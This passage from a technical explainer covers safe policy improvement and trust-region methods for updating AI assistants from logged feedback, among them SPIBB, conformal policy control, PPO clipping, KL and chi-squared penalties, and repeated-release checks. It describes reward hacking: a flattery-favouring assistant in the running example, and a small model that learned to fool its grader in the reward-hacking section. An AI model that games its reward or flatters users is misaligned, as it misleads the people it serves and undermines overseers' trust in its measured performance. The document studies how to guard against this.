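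$$N=\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|\,2^{|\mathcal X|}}{\delta}$$

times, then the policy that looks best in the log is, with probability 1 − δ, at most ζ worse than the best possible policy, and therefore at most ζ worse than the baseline. With ζ = 0.01, this requires about 438,000 replies in each style. The assistant flatters one user in a hundred, so it would have to give about 44 million replies to collect that many flattering ones. Even then, the guarantee would allow the company to lose almost a fifth of its thumbs-up.

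The SPIBB theorem has a larger constant than this condition. With a threshold of 438,000, ζ equals 0.02 minus the estimated gain. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the extra factor of two is unnecessary but haven't proved it.

The deployment test needs far less data than SPIBB's formula for the same tolerance. If the company accepts a loss of 0.01, the required minimum falls to 0.0412, and "Always B" passes on the 10,000 test replies, only 900 of which are clarifying questions. The comparison relies on the normal approximation, but the difference is very large. SPIBB's formula must hold for any environment and reward distribution, including tasks where each action affects what happens next.

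SPIBB has an advantage for such tasks. Laroche and colleagues point out that methods based on importance weights need exponentially more data as the number of steps grows, because the weights multiply. If the largest possible total reward stays the same, SPIBB's tolerated loss grows only in proportion to the effective number of steps, 1/(1 − γ).

### Experiments with much smaller thresholds

Thresholds far below the theoretical ones have worked well in practice. Laroche and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid of 25 squares to reach a goal in the opposite corner. The agent moved in its chosen direction only 75% of the time. The baseline's value was 0.4, and the best possible value was 0.6. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times and recorded the average result across all runs and across the worst 1%.

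Choosing the policy that looked best in the log, without any safeguard, improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, even with some very large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the log only once or twice, so a lucky outcome could make them look excellent.

With a threshold of 20, SPIBB avoided these failures and came close to the best possible value on large logs. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, the count condition would require about 8 million records of each action in each square. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why SPIBB was safe in this experiment.

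Thomas and colleagues' procedure was also nearly safe on the grid, but Laroche and colleagues ran it with a confidence level of only 10%, which gave the best compromise between safety and improvement. At higher levels it presumably kept the baseline more often. The comparison therefore shows how cautious the procedure is on small logs but gives little evidence of how it performs in its intended setting.

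The researchers then generated random environments with 50 states and four actions, and baselines of varying quality. When the baseline was poor, optimising without a safeguard worked best on average and in the worst runs, while SPIBB was too cautious on small logs. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs. A company with a carefully tuned assistant is probably closer to the second case, since most large changes to a good policy make it worse.

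### Letting rare actions become rarer

Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant of SPIBB that can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. If flattery had earned a thumbs-up only 2% of the time in the log, an assistant trained with standard SPIBB would still flatter one user in a hundred, while one trained with the variant would flatter none. At the actual thumbs-up rate of 8%, both methods give the same result.

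The variant was safer than standard SPIBB in most experiments and usually found better policies. However, the proof doesn't cover it, because it can drop a good action after a few unlucky records. It probably did well because a sensible baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so rare actions are often bad. When the researchers collected the grid data with a random policy instead, standard SPIBB did slightly better. The variant may also be a poor choice for a company that retrains repeatedly, because once it drops an action, the next log will contain no evidence about that action.

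### A budget instead of a threshold

SPIBB lets the probability of an action change completely or not at all. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget. In each situation, the new policy has to satisfy

$$\sum_a e(a)\,\big|\pi(a)-\pi_b(a)\big|\;\le\;\epsilon$$

where *e*(*a*) is an error bound that shrinks as the log contains more records of the action. One of their formulas for it is

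$$e(a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(a)}\ln\frac{2\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|}{\delta}}$$

where *N*(*a*) is the action's count in that situation. With δ = 0.05, this gives 0.03 for direct replies, 0.10 for clarifying questions and 0.31 for flattery. Changing the probability of flattery therefore uses about three times as much of the budget as the same change to clarifying questions. But replacing a direct reply with flattery also has three times the estimated gain. Since both changes use the same small amount of budget for the direct reply, flattery comes out slightly ahead. With a budget of 0.01, the best allowed policy raises flattery from 1% to 3.9% and gives correspondingly fewer direct replies.

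For single replies, we can check directly whether this policy is safe. With at least 95% probability, each style's true rate lies within *e*(*a*) of its observed rate, so the value can fall by at most the budget of 0.01. The log has far too few flattering replies to justify a complete switch, but a small change can lower the value only slightly.

Tasks with several steps are more difficult. Nadjahi and colleagues' safety proofs require either a further restriction on the new policy or an additional assumption about the environment. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) showed that the claim of provable safety for the soft algorithms doesn't hold. They developed corrected versions with a valid proof, but found that the guarantees become useful only with huge amounts of data. Another of their versions, a heuristic, performed best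 on their two benchmarks.

### When the baseline is unknown

SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities, so it needs to know them. If the company didn't store them, it can estimate them by counting how often each action occurs in each situation. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, prove that a guarantee still holds, but with a larger failure probability, δ + 2δ′, and a larger tolerance. The tolerance increases by

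$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|+4\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}$$

where *R*max is the largest reward for a single action and *n* is the number of independent conversations. For the three-style log with δ′ = 0.025, the increase is 0.069, more than the baseline's entire value. Raising the threshold doesn't reduce it, because even a policy that copies the estimated baseline exactly may differ from the real one.

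Simão and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated helicopter that scores higher the closer it lands to a target. The baseline scored 2.27 on average. The table shows how often policies trained on 1,000 different logs scored above that average. The estimated baselines come from a neural network trained to predict the logged actions.

| Method | Better than baseline, 3,000 steps | Better than baseline, 10,000 steps | Average score, 10,000 steps |
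|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.1% | 7.6% | 0.25 |
| Penalty for rare actions | 0.6% | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| SPIBB, known baseline | 92.8% | 99.2% | 3.34 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 97.3% | 2.97 |
| Soft SPIBB, known baseline | 99.0% | 100% | 3.54 |
| Soft SPIBB, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 99.6% | 3.30 |

Estimating the baseline did considerable harm with the smaller logs and little with the larger ones. The soft version coped better in both cases.

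In these simulations, the log contained everything the old policy had used to make its decisions. This was not true in Jeunen and London's example with a popular item and a niche item, where the old recommender used information about who the fans were that was missing from the log. The old recommender satisfied about 77% of users, but a baseline estimated from the log would show the niche item to a random 42% of users and satisfy only 57%. A policy that looks identical to the old one in the log would therefore make the service much worse.

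### When replies are free text

Counting works when the actions are three reply styles, but the same long reply almost never occurs twice. If SPIBB treated each text as a separate action, every count would fall below any useful threshold and the algorithm would return the old model. The company can count styles instead if it assumes that the new version writes as well as the old one within each style.

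Another solution is a pseudo-count, which also gives partial credit for similar records. In the helicopter experiments, the position and speed were never exactly the same twice, so the researchers used

$$\tilde N(x,a)=\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}\max\Big\{0,\;1-\frac{\lVert x-x_i\rVert}{d_0}\Big\}$$

A record of the same action in an identical situation counts as 1, one halfway to the cut-off distance *d*₀ counts as 0.5, and one beyond *d*₀ counts as 0. For free text, a company would have to measure the similarity of replies as well as situations. It could compare embeddings, but a safe instruction and its dangerous negation might then count as evidence for each other.

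Simão and colleagues say that SPIBB is currently limited by the lack of good methods for measuring this uncertainty. Researchers had developed pseudo-counts for neural networks mainly to encourage exploration, and these were not robust enough for safety. If pseudo-counts fail to identify a rare action, an exploration method misses an opportunity to try it, but SPIBB would stop protecting users from it.

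Likelihood ratios avoid counting altogether. A language model can calculate the probability of any reply, including one that appears nowhere in the log. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this to limit how much more likely a candidate π can make a reply than a safe policy π₀ does. Their restricted policy is

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big\{\pi(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big\}$$

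Suppose a candidate policy gives 10% direct replies, 10% clarifying questions and 80% flattery. With β = 0.1, the formula returns the old policy. With β = 1, it gives 50% direct replies, 45% clarifying questions and 5% flattery. When β is 80 or more, it returns the candidate.

The company can sample from the restricted policy without computing its probabilities for every possible text. It draws a reply from the candidate, keeps it with probability min{1, βπ₀/π}, and draws again if it discards the reply. With β = 1, this keeps every direct reply, 90% of clarifying questions and 1.25% of flattering replies, so the assistant has to generate five replies on average for each one it shows. For long texts, the ratios π₀/π can be as extreme as importance weights, and the company may have to discard far more replies.

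To choose β, the company defines a loss, such as 1 for a complaint and 0 otherwise, and an acceptable average loss α. It then reweights the safe policy's records to estimate the loss at increasing values of β. The estimate allows for the next user having the worst possible loss. The company uses the last β before the estimate exceeds α.

The theorem guarantees that the restricted policy's expected loss is at most α plus a term that depends on how much the chosen β changes when one record changes. The proof assumes exact weights, but these take too much computation, so the researchers approximate them in practice.

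This guarantee differs from the one for safe policy improvement. It limits the average loss over all the logs the company might have collected, so an individual log can lead to a policy with a loss above α. It also does not directly compare the new policy with the baseline. If 2% of users complain now and the company sets α at 5%, the complaint rate can more than double without violating the guarantee.

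Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on the design of artificial sequences that resemble biological molecules. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and without the limit, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules of the task. The method controlled this share while the model continued to find better sequences. With α above 0.6, the restricted model found slightly better sequences than the unrestricted one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts on invalid sequences. In another test, the method chose which data to collect for three prediction tasks and kept rule violations at the target of 20%.

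They also tested a related method that removes doubtful claims from medical answers GPT-3.5 Turbo has already written. It kept the share of false claims at or below the chosen limit and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives did. The sequence experiment is therefore the only one of the three in which the researchers limited how a language model's own policy could change, and its sequences were much shorter than most assistant replies.

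## Trust regions: limiting how far a policy may move

With baseline bootstrapping, a company checks for each action whether the log has enough records to justify a change. A trust region limits how far the updated policy may move from a reference policy, however many records support the move. Researchers developed the idea for simulated robots and games, and language model developers now commonly use a version of it.

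### Two measures of distance

The total variation distance between two policies in a situation *x* is half the summed absolute difference between their action probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi_0)=\frac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid x)-\pi_0(a\mid x)\big|$$

The total variation distance between two policies is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. One minus this distance is the replication rate, which developers of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa have used to limit how far each update moves the policy.

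The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the importance weight over the new policy's actions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid x)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}$$

Switching from the logging policy in the three-style log to "always C" gives a total variation distance of 0.99 and a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. The KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. It is infinite in the order shown if the new policy can take an action that the old one never takes, and in the reverse order if the new policy drops an action that the old one takes, as "always C" does.

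Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures. The total variation distance is at most √(*D*<sub>KL</sub>/2), so a limit on KL divergence also limits total variation.

### From mixtures to clipping

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) deals with tasks in which each action affects later situations. If the estimates contain errors, a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate can be much worse than the old one. Kakade and Langford therefore move only part of the way towards such a policy π′:

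$$\pi_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\pi'$$

They call this conservative policy iteration. Its guarantee uses the advantage of an action, which is how much more total reward it brings than the old policy's average in the same situation. Let 𝔸 be the average advantage of π′ over the situations that the old policy encounters, and ε the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that π′ has in any one situation. The value then rises by at least

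$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb A-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\Big)$$

where γ is the discount factor. The first term is the gain if the new policy encountered the same situations as the old one. The second is a penalty, because the new policy's actions will lead to different situations. If values lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9 and 𝔸 is 0.03, the recommended α is 0.00075 and the guaranteed gain is about 0.0001.

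For single replies, γ is 0, so the penalty is zero and the formula favours a complete switch. The theorem assumes the advantages are known and covers only changes in the situations that arise. So it gives no reason for caution with the three-style log, where the doubt is about how far to trust eight thumbs-up.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee from mixtures to any new policy, with the largest total variation distance in any situation in place of α. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, solves

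$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)}\,A(x,a)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le\delta$$

where *A* is the advantage. The algorithm departs from the theorem in two ways. The penalty in the theorem would make each step very small, so the researchers set the limit δ by hand. A separate limit for every situation would be impractical, so they limit the average. In their experiments, the average limit worked about as well as the strict one. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later derived a worst-case loss for updates with an average limit, which grows with δ.

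Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), is simpler to compute. With ρ for the ratio of new to old probability, it maximises the average of

$$\min\big\{\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big\}$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it, and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose a logged flattering reply did better than average. Training on that record raises the probability of flattery from 0.01 to 0.012. Beyond that point the record no longer contributes to the increase.

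Clipping removes the incentive to move further but does not enforce a limit. A single large training step can carry the probability past 0.012. Updates from other records can too, because all the probabilities depend on the same network weights. Once the probability is past 0.012, the clipped record does nothing to pull it back. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) showed that PPO neither strictly limits the ratio nor enforces a trust region, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that a policy can move arbitrarily far beyond the clipping range.

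PPO nevertheless performed well on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while training without a limit averaged −0.39. The best fixed KL penalty scored 0.72. An adaptive penalty, whose weight doubles when an update moves the policy more than 1.5 times the target distance and halves when it moves the policy less than the target divided by 1.5, scored 0.74. The rewards in these tasks were correct by definition, so the scores are evidence of stable training but not of how PPO handles flawed rewards.

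Clipping suits language models less well. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the total variation distance is half the average of |ρ − 1| over all possible tokens, whereas PPO checks the ratio of only the sampled token. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. PPO does not clip a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, because the ratio is 0.81, even though 19% of the probability has moved. The paper's alternative blocks updates based on an estimate of the distance itself. With this method, a 30-billion-parameter model trained more stably than with clipping and did better on competition mathematics.

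TRPO and PPO both measure distance from the policy that produced the latest batch of data. This reference policy changes with every update, so a long series of small steps can end far from the original policy.

### The KL penalty

Training on human feedback usually adds a penalty for distance from a fixed reference, typically the model as it was before this stage of training. Meta has used such a penalty for its chat models. The objective is

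$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,a)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and, as *GARDO* (2025) sets out in work on image generators, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,a)/\beta}$$

For the three-style log, with the observed thumbs-up rates as rewards and the logging policy as the reference, this gives the following policies.

| β | Direct reply | Clarifying question | Flattering reply | Total variation | Estimated value |
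|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.01 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.056 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.080 |

With β = 0.01, clarifying questions become twice as common, and flattery, the style with the fewest records, becomes fifteen times as common. The estimated gain of 0.005 has a standard error of 0.004. If three of the eight people who liked flattery had not clicked, flattery's share would be 0.9% instead of 15%.

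The formula does not include the number of records. A log with a hundred times as many replies and the same rates would lead to the same policy, although it would provide far better evidence. The penalty measures how far the policy has moved, and even a small move can be based on very little data. A company that wants protection against chance error has to add it separately, for example by replacing the observed rates with lower confidence bounds.

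### A cap on harm that nobody has measured

A limit on distance can also restrict outcomes that the company has never recorded. Let *h*(*x*, *a*) be the probability that a reply leads to some outcome, such as a user following dangerous advice. In one situation, the average changes by

$$\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid x)-\pi_0(a\mid x)\big)\,h(x,a)$$

The actions that become more likely gain a total probability of *D*<sub>TV</sub>, and the others lose the same amount. The sum is largest if the outcome always follows the actions that gain and never follows the ones that lose. Therefore

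$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[h]\big|\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi_0)$$

The same holds for any quantity between 0 and 1. With a replication rate of 99%, an update can raise the average rate of any harm by at most one percentage point, even if the reward is completely wrong. This limit can be derived without a reward or a log of reactions, assuming that users make the same requests as before and that a given reply has the same effect whichever policy produces it.

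The cap also limits benefits. At 99% replication, the assistant can raise flattery from 1% to 2% of replies, for an estimated gain of three thumbs-up per 10,000 replies. The KL penalty with β = 0.01 permits a larger gain, but its total variation distance of 0.23 would allow an unmeasured harm to rise by up to 23 percentage points.

One percentage point is also a lot for a rare harm. A problem that affects one user in 1,000 could grow to affect 11 in 1,000. A limit on the likelihood ratio suits rare harms better, because if no reply becomes more than twice as likely in any situation, no outcome can become more than twice as common. Prinster and colleagues restrict this ratio in their conformal method. They observe that developers usually set distance limits by trial and error, although developers care about the risk.

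#### Harm to one group

Suppose 1% of users describe chest pain. A candidate policy could change every reply to these users and none to anyone else, and its average replication rate would still be 99%. The harm rate across all users would rise by at most one percentage point, even if the rate among people with chest pain went from 0% to 100%.

A limit that holds in every situation would prevent this, but TRPO's limit on the average divergence would not. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that limiting the average KL divergence can't control the worst case. In their proof, the divergence is 1 in a situation that arises with probability *p* and 0 everywhere else. The average is then *p*, which can be arbitrarily small while the worst case stays at 1.

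#### Long texts

If the action is a whole text, small changes in each token compound. If the replication rate is 99% for every token, the guaranteed replication rate for a 200-token text is only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the probability of a harm could rise by as much as 87 percentage points.

KL divergence also accumulates across tokens. An average of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over a 200-token text. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by 1, which is already its maximum possible value. To guarantee through this inequality that the probability of harm rises by no more than one percentage point, the divergence of the whole text would have to stay below 0.0002. A model that reworded every answer would exceed that limit even if the changes harmed no one.

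The one-point cap remains useful if the company changes only the choice of style and lets the old model write the text in each style. The distance between the old and new distributions of texts then equals the distance between the old and new distributions of styles.

TRPO's guarantee of improvement is even weaker for long texts. For a text of 4,096 tokens with a divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token, Li and colleagues calculate that the predicted change in average reward could be wrong by up to 1,677, although rewards lie between 0 and 1. They derive tighter bounds and describe the resulting guarantees as the first useful ones for long texts, but their best bound in this example is still 8.2, or 4.1 with more information about the policies. The total variation argument gives a more useful limit here. With the divergence of 0.01 that they assume for the whole text, the average of any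 outcome scored between 0 and 1 can change by at most about 0.07. This limits how far the average reward can fall but doesn't show that it will rise.

#### Conversations

Changes also accumulate from turn to turn. If the updated assistant makes the same choice as before 99% of the time at each turn, it may reproduce only 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of 20-turn conversations. The cap on harm per conversation is then 18 points. To lower the cap to one point, a company has to keep the distance at each turn to about 0.0005.

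### KL control in an early chatbot

In 2019, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested a KL penalty on a chatbot that learned from stored conversations. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* describes a log of 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies, collected with over 40 models. The researchers computed rewards from users' reactions, such as positive sentiment, laughter, conversation length and the number of words typed. They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions.

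They then put the newly trained chatbots online. Ninety paid workers gave 718 ratings, judging quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales. The table shows the average quality rating and the total over all five scales.

| Training method | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Limited to samples from the original model | 1.64 | 10.58 |
| No penalty | 1.87 | 11.91 |
| No penalty, cautious reward estimates | 1.85 | 11.07 |
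| KL penalty, standard learning rule | 2.38 | 13.98 |
| KL penalty, softer learning rule | 2.33 | 14.67 |
| KL penalty, softer rule, average of several models as reference | 2.60 | 14.44 |

Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question at every turn and always wrote replies of the maximum length, which contained much nonsense. With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. The difference in total rating between the two groups was statistically significant.

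The KL penalty prevented a collapse, but the chatbots trained with it did not get better quality ratings than the original model. They did draw more of the reactions that the researchers had rewarded. Jaques and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement to the reward, which captured only part of what makes a conversation good. In a separate comparison of individual rewards, training on the sentiment of users' messages gave the highest total rating, 15.40. Training on upvotes and downvotes gave 13.00, because users voted too rarely.

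### Does a KL penalty stop over-optimisation?

A policy over-optimises when its score on a reward model keeps rising while its true quality falls. In a 2023 experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured true quality with a second, stronger reward model (summarised in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Training against the weaker model eventually lowered the score on the stronger one. The same happened when they left the policy unchanged and picked whichever of several replies the weaker model scored highest.

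More recent papers also conclude that a KL penalty reduces the problem without removing its cause. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), the penalty can reduce reward hacking significantly, but it also restricts what the model can learn. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge", because the policy still maximises the same faulty reward, only over a smaller range. In the three-style log, the policy moves towards flattery whether or not it helps users, reaching 1.3% flattery with β = 0.1 and 15% with β = 0.01.

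Some developers have dropped the penalty for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance, but that omitting it makes reward hacking more likely when a reward model or another language model grades the answers.

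One method penalises policies for which a small change in the network's weights would change the reward sharply, instead of penalising how far the policy moves. The theory is that exploits of a faulty reward tend to sit on narrow peaks. In one test, a small model solved school mathematics problems and a somewhat larger model, which had the correct answers, graded it. Without the penalty, the small model learned to fool the grader and its true score collapsed. The penalty prevented this, and it also beat a KL penalty in tests with reward models and rule-based rewards.

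The theory assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge they have not shown that the method avoids broad regions where the reward is wrong. Flattery may be such a region, because if users reward compliments in almost any wording, the recorded reward has no narrow peak for the method to avoid.

### A penalty that follows coverage

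Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence is too weak a penalty for replies that the data covers poorly. They use the chi-squared divergence, which in its standard form is

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}-1$$

One plus the chi-squared divergence is the average importance weight under the new policy, and it largely determines the variance of inverse propensity scoring. If a policy always gives one particular reply, its KL divergence from the reference policy grows only with the logarithm of one over that reply's reference probability, while the chi-squared divergence and the variance grow in proportion to one over that probability. For a reply with a reference probability of one in a million, the KL divergence is about 14 and the chi-squared divergence is about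 a million.

Suppose we choose the weight of a chi-squared penalty so that its best policy for the three-style log has the same estimated value as the KL policy with β = 0.01. The chi-squared policy then gives 57% direct replies, 33% clarifying questions and 10% flattery. Flattery is still ten times as common as in the log, but more of the gain comes from clarifying questions than under the KL policy, and the log has nine times as many records of clarifying questions as of flattery.

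The difference is much larger for very rare replies. Suppose a fourth reply has a reference probability of one in a million, and the reward model wrongly predicts a 20% thumbs-up rate for it. Under the KL penalty, the reply's probability rises to 71%, because it grows exponentially with the predicted reward. Under the chi-squared penalty, the reply's probability grows only in proportion to the predicted advantage and stays below 0.01%.

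Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, combines both penalties and changes only one line of the preference-training method DPO. They prove that, as with other pessimistic methods, the amount of data χPO needs to match a given policy depends on how well the log covers that policy, not the alternatives. χPO should therefore never end up much worse than the reference.

The proof assumes the Bradley–Terry model of people's choices. Huang and colleagues also show that no method can give this guarantee for preferences in general. Like the variance penalty, χPO would still favor flattery if the log held plenty of evidence that people prefer it.

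### Limits that hold for most examples

An average limit can hide large changes in a few cases. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) replaces it with a limit on how many cases get worse. The setting is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. A developer also keeps a set of requests with safe answers. For each one, the method measures the loss of safety as

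$$\Delta_i=\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)-\ln\pi(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where *yᵢ* is the safe answer. If the average loss must stay below 0.1, 5% of the safe answers could still have a loss of almost 2 each, which would make them about seven times less likely. Entesari and Fazlyab instead require that at most 5% of the examples have a loss above 0.1. Whenever a training step would break this rule, the method makes the smallest correction that avoids it.

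They tested three models on three tasks, with harmful answers making up half the training data, and counted harmful responses to 700 new requests. The table shows the results, in per cent, for a model with four billion parameters.

| | Harmful, sentiment task | Accuracy, sentiment task | Harmful, maths task | Accuracy, maths task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35 | 94 | 35 | 17 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55 | 97 | 64 | 63 |
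| With the limit | 34 | 96 | 36 | 27 |

On the sentiment task, the limit kept the model as safe as before with almost no loss in performance, but on the maths task it prevented most of the improvement in accuracy. The limit also preserves the faults of the reference model. One of the other models gave harmful responses to 79% of the requests before fine-tuning and to 78–79% afterwards.

The method checks small random batches of examples, so the limit may not hold throughout training. It also measures how likely the model is to give the stored safe answers, which may differ from what it actually writes. The method allows 5% of examples to get worse, and these can all concern the same kind of user. To protect people who describe chest pain, for example, a developer would need enough examples of such requests and a separate limit for them.

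## Repeated updates: release checks, fresh data and drift

A limit on how far one update may move a policy applies only to the change from one version to the next. A company that retrains weekly makes 52 such changes a year, and it trains each new version on the previous version's log.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each weekly update has a 5% chance of making the assistant worse by more than the tolerated loss. If the updates fail independently, the chance that all 52 in a year succeed is 0.95⁵², or about 7%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 93%. The guarantee permits this failure rate, but a company with good candidate updates would fail less often.

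To keep the risk for the whole year at 5%, the company could allow each update a risk of 0.05/52, or about 0.1%. The lower confidence bound then lies 3.1 standard errors below the estimate instead of 1.645. In the three-style log, "always B" had an even chance of passing the deployment test with about 23,000 test replies. At the stricter level, it would need about 82,000 for the same chance.

The tolerated loss adds up too. If each version is allowed to have a value 0.002 lower than the one before it, 26 updates can reduce value by 0.052, more than the assistant's entire value of 0.0512.

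Even if each update can change the assistant only slightly, the changes can accumulate. If each update may raise a reply's probability by up to 20%, fifteen updates can multiply it by 1.2¹⁵, or about 15. Flattery could then grow from 1% of replies to 15%, even though each update stayed within PPO's usual clipping range. Limits on total variation add instead of multiplying. After 26 updates that each keep 99% of the previous version's behaviour, up to 26% of the assistant's behaviour may have changed, and the cap on any unmeasured harm has risen from one percentage point to 26. The total change is smaller if later updates partly undo earlier ones, but the updates will tend to push in the same direction if the recorded reward consistently favours flattery.

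### What the next log can correct

New logs also help the company correct some mistakes. Suppose an update raises flattery to 15% of replies because of the eight thumbs-up. The next 10,000 replies will include about 1,500 flattering ones, and the standard error of flattery's thumbs-up rate will fall from 2.7 percentage points to about 0.7. If the true thumbs-up rate is only 5%, the company will almost certainly find out.

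Underestimating a style by chance is harder to correct than overestimating it. If clarifying questions had happened to get 36 thumbs-up instead of 54, an update might have dropped them, and later logs would contain no clarifying questions to reveal the mistake. A company can prevent this by keeping a minimum probability for every acceptable style.

However, a new log doesn't correct a faulty reward. If users click thumbs-up on flattery that doesn't help them, the new log only confirms the 8% rate.

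### Fixed and moving baselines

A company can compare each candidate with the current version or with a fixed earlier one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this choice for diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. They call an update acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and not worse by more than a set margin on any other.

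One simulation tracked the share of ill patients the software detects and the share of healthy patients it clears, and allowed a margin of 5 percentage points for decline in each. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Every version was therefore acceptable compared with its predecessor, but any two successive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A rule that compared each candidate only with the last approved version let both measures decline significantly. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

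Comparing every candidate with the original version limits the total decline, but it also allows the loss of every later improvement. In the three-style example, an assistant that had improved from 0.0512 to 0.060 could fall back to 0.0512 and still pass. Feng and colleagues ran a second simulation in which the proposed versions first improved and then alternately declined and improved. Comparing with the original version performed worst, and comparing with the last approved version gave the best average performance.

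Their own rule requires a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It also sets an error budget, which is an allowance for bad approvals. Each test uses up part of the budget, and the company gets that part back once the test is far enough in the past (15 periods in the simulations). Otherwise, the company would soon have almost no budget left and could approve very little. The rule prevented the steady decline in the first simulation while allowing most improvements in others.

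*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that these testing procedures control the error rate only if the data come from one unchanging distribution over the entire period.

When the original version of an assistant serves as a fixed baseline, off-policy estimates of its value become noisy after many updates, because recent logs contain few replies like the ones it gave. Developers can avoid this by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on the original version.

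### Checking while the data arrive

Teams that update often also tend to recheck a candidate with more data when its confidence interval is inconclusive. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, explain that this invalidates an ordinary interval, which holds only for a sample size chosen in advance. If a single test has a 5% chance of approving a candidate that is no better than the baseline, a second check after doubling the data raises that chance to about 8%. With unlimited checks, it approaches 100%.

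A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals [*L*ₜ, *U*ₜ], one for each number of records *t*, that satisfies

$$\Pr\big(L_t\le V(\pi)\le U_t\ \text{ for every } t\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Because the intervals hold for every *t* at once, the team may check them as often as it likes and release the candidate as soon as its lower limit exceeds the baseline's value. Waudby-Smith and colleagues call this "gated deployment", a term they take from *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021). The interval at any given time is wider than one designed to hold only at that time.

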